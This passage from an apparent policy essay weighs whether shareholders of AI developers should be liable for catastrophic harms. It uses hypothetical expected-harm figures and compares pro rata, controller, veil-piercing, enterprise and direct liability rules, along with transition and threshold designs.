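Bainbridge and Henderson (2016), in *Limited Liability: A Legal and Economic Analysis*, argue that capping investors' losses lets businesses take more risks at a lower cost. LoPucki counts them among the scholars who call limited liability one of mankind's greatest ideas. LoPucki calls it "one of mankind's dumbest mistakes" when it applies to torts, arguing that it attracts extra capital only to the extent that the companies receiving it push their costs onto other people.

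But a new technology can also give other people benefits that its developer never gets paid for. Suppose a model would earn the developer $4 billion and give the public another $100 billion in better medicine and cheaper services, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, so society gains $99 billion on average if the developer releases the model. Under limited liability, the developer expects to pay $0.5 billion in damages and releases it. If the developer and its owners were liable for all the damages, they would expect to pay $5 billion and would keep the model off the market. Leaving victims unpaid is a clumsy solution, since it encourages developers to release dangerous models whether or not they are useful. A government could instead pay for some of the model's public benefits or cover part of the excess damages itself.

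Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, makes a historical case for limiting liability. He says America's most innovative technologies have very often been ones with little exposure to lawsuits, such as COVID vaccines, rocket launches and most software. He warns that tort liability could bring software's dynamism to a halt.

This warning is mainly about ordinary lawsuits, which could number in the thousands. Making shareholders liable would not add to them, because shareholders would owe money only after the hypothetical developer had paid out $0.5 trillion. Ball treats catastrophes separately and thinks liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent them, because managers tend not to think about such extreme costs. If so, those costs are unlikely to stop managers from building useful models, though they could still frighten investors. Ball suggests that a collective scheme like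 the nuclear industry's federally supported insurance might eventually work for catastrophes.

Companies have attracted many investors without limited liability. By 1844 England had almost 1,000 joint-stock companies, some with thousands of shareholders, although any shareholder could owe all of a company's debts. Massachusetts and Rhode Island adopted limited liability later than Connecticut and New Hampshire, and Hansmann and Kraakman report no conspicuous harm to industry in the two late-adopting states. But those shareholders rarely faced large tort claims, and the Canadian trusts invested more once their investors were protected from liability. A pro rata rule would probably slow some AI investment, and whether that would be a loss depends on which projects investors dropped.

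### Fairness to passive shareholders

People who own an AI developer's shares through an index fund did not choose the company, and they cannot tell it what to do. Schley adds that shareholders do not own the company's property, so someone with Apple shares cannot take an iPad from a shop. On this view, a share is a contract with the company, much like a loan, and holding one is no reason to be blamed for the company's wrongs.

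The usual answer is that shareholders profit from the same risks. Verstein describes how a company can harm millions of people and go bankrupt, leaving the victims with almost nothing while shareholders keep the profits they already received. Lenders do not share in those profits the same way, so the comparison with a loan is weak.

Taken alone, though, this answer supports making shareholders return their gains, but not obviously charging $45,000 to someone who bought $10,000 of shares last month and has gained nothing. A better argument is that once the rule is in force, buyers pay less for the shares because of the liability, which compensates them in advance for taking it on. The future victims of an epidemic are just as passive as shareholders, but nobody compensates them in advance for the risk they run. This argument assumes that buyers understand the risk, and it doesn't justify liability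 for people who bought before the law changed.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Whom it reaches | Ease of collection | Main cost | Main escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata liability | Everyone who holds shares on the liability date | Hard, unless one court can bill them all | Dearer capital, and large bills for staff and savers | Holding notes, or moving shares abroad |
| Controller liability | Owners able to direct the company | Fairly easy if control is clear and the owner is rich | Fewer owners willing to take charge | Stopping just short of control |
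| Veil piercing | An owner who abused the company form | Hard, because courts look for abuse case by case | Long and unpredictable lawsuits | Proper accounts and a respectable amount of capital |
| Enterprise liability | Linked companies that run one business | Fairly easy once a court treats them as one | Groups may avoid sharing staff and services | Giving the risky work to an independent firm |
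| Direct liability | A parent, investor or partner that did wrong | Easy from a rich company, but fault is hard to prove | Backers may avoid safety work | Staying away from decisions |

Controller liability would usually take only one lawsuit to enforce, as LoPucki argues. But if the controlling owner has no money, that lawsuit is worth less than a more difficult one against a shareholder with trillions.

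Veil piercing and direct liability would add the least to the cost of capital, because an investor who behaves properly should owe nothing under either. For the same reason, victims could often collect only from the developer's own assets. A legislature that adopted a pro rata or controller rule could keep both, since they make investors liable for misconduct whatever the size of their shareholding.

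### Applying a new rule to existing shares

The two-year delay that Hansmann and Kraakman propose would give shareholders time to diversify, but it would not stop the shares from falling. At a 5% discount rate, a cost of $4.5 billion a year forever would be equivalent to $90 billion today, or 9% of the hypothetical developer's value. The delay would only reduce the fall to about 8%. Shareholders could not avoid the loss by selling, because buyers would also know about the rule.

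A legislature could spare existing shareholders by making only new shares carry liability, but the rule would then take a very long time to have much effect. If only the new shares in Anthropic's listing had been liable, victims could have claimed about 5% of any excess damages. The case for letting existing shareholders take the loss is that part of their shares' value came from being able to leave victims unpaid.

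Models released before the law changed are a harder case because the effect of shareholder liability depends on whether the developer still controls them. If the developer still runs a model on its own computers, it can monitor users or withdraw the model, and making shareholders liable for later harm would give it a reason to do so. If it has published the model for anyone to download, it can no longer recall every copy, so shareholder liability would compensate victims but could do little to prevent the harm.

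### A narrower rule

Legislators might limit the rule to the largest AI developers. Other companies could then raise money as they do now, but there would be a reason to move dangerous work to small developers. Hansmann and Kraakman expect companies to structure themselves to fall just outside any such limit. When an earlier proposal would have removed limited liability from companies with 25 or fewer shareholders, they predicted that many risky firms would be set up with 26. New York's $500 million revenue test would encourage the same response if it determined whether shareholders were liable. A test based on what a model can do would be harder to avoid than one based on company size, but regulators would need to measure dangerous abilities reliably.

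Limiting the rule to catastrophic harm would change little for a rich developer, because its shareholders would owe nothing until the company ran out of money. It would matter more for a small biology company with $10 million. If the rule began at $1 billion of harm, victims of a $900 million accident could collect only the $10 million and any insurance. Lawyers would also fight over whether the damage was $990 million or $1.01 billion. Making shareholders pay only for harm above $1 billion would remove the sudden jump in liability at the threshold. A threshold based on harm also has an advantage over one based on ownership or revenue, because a company can rearrange its shareholders or sales to avoid the rule but cannot choose the size of an accident in advance.
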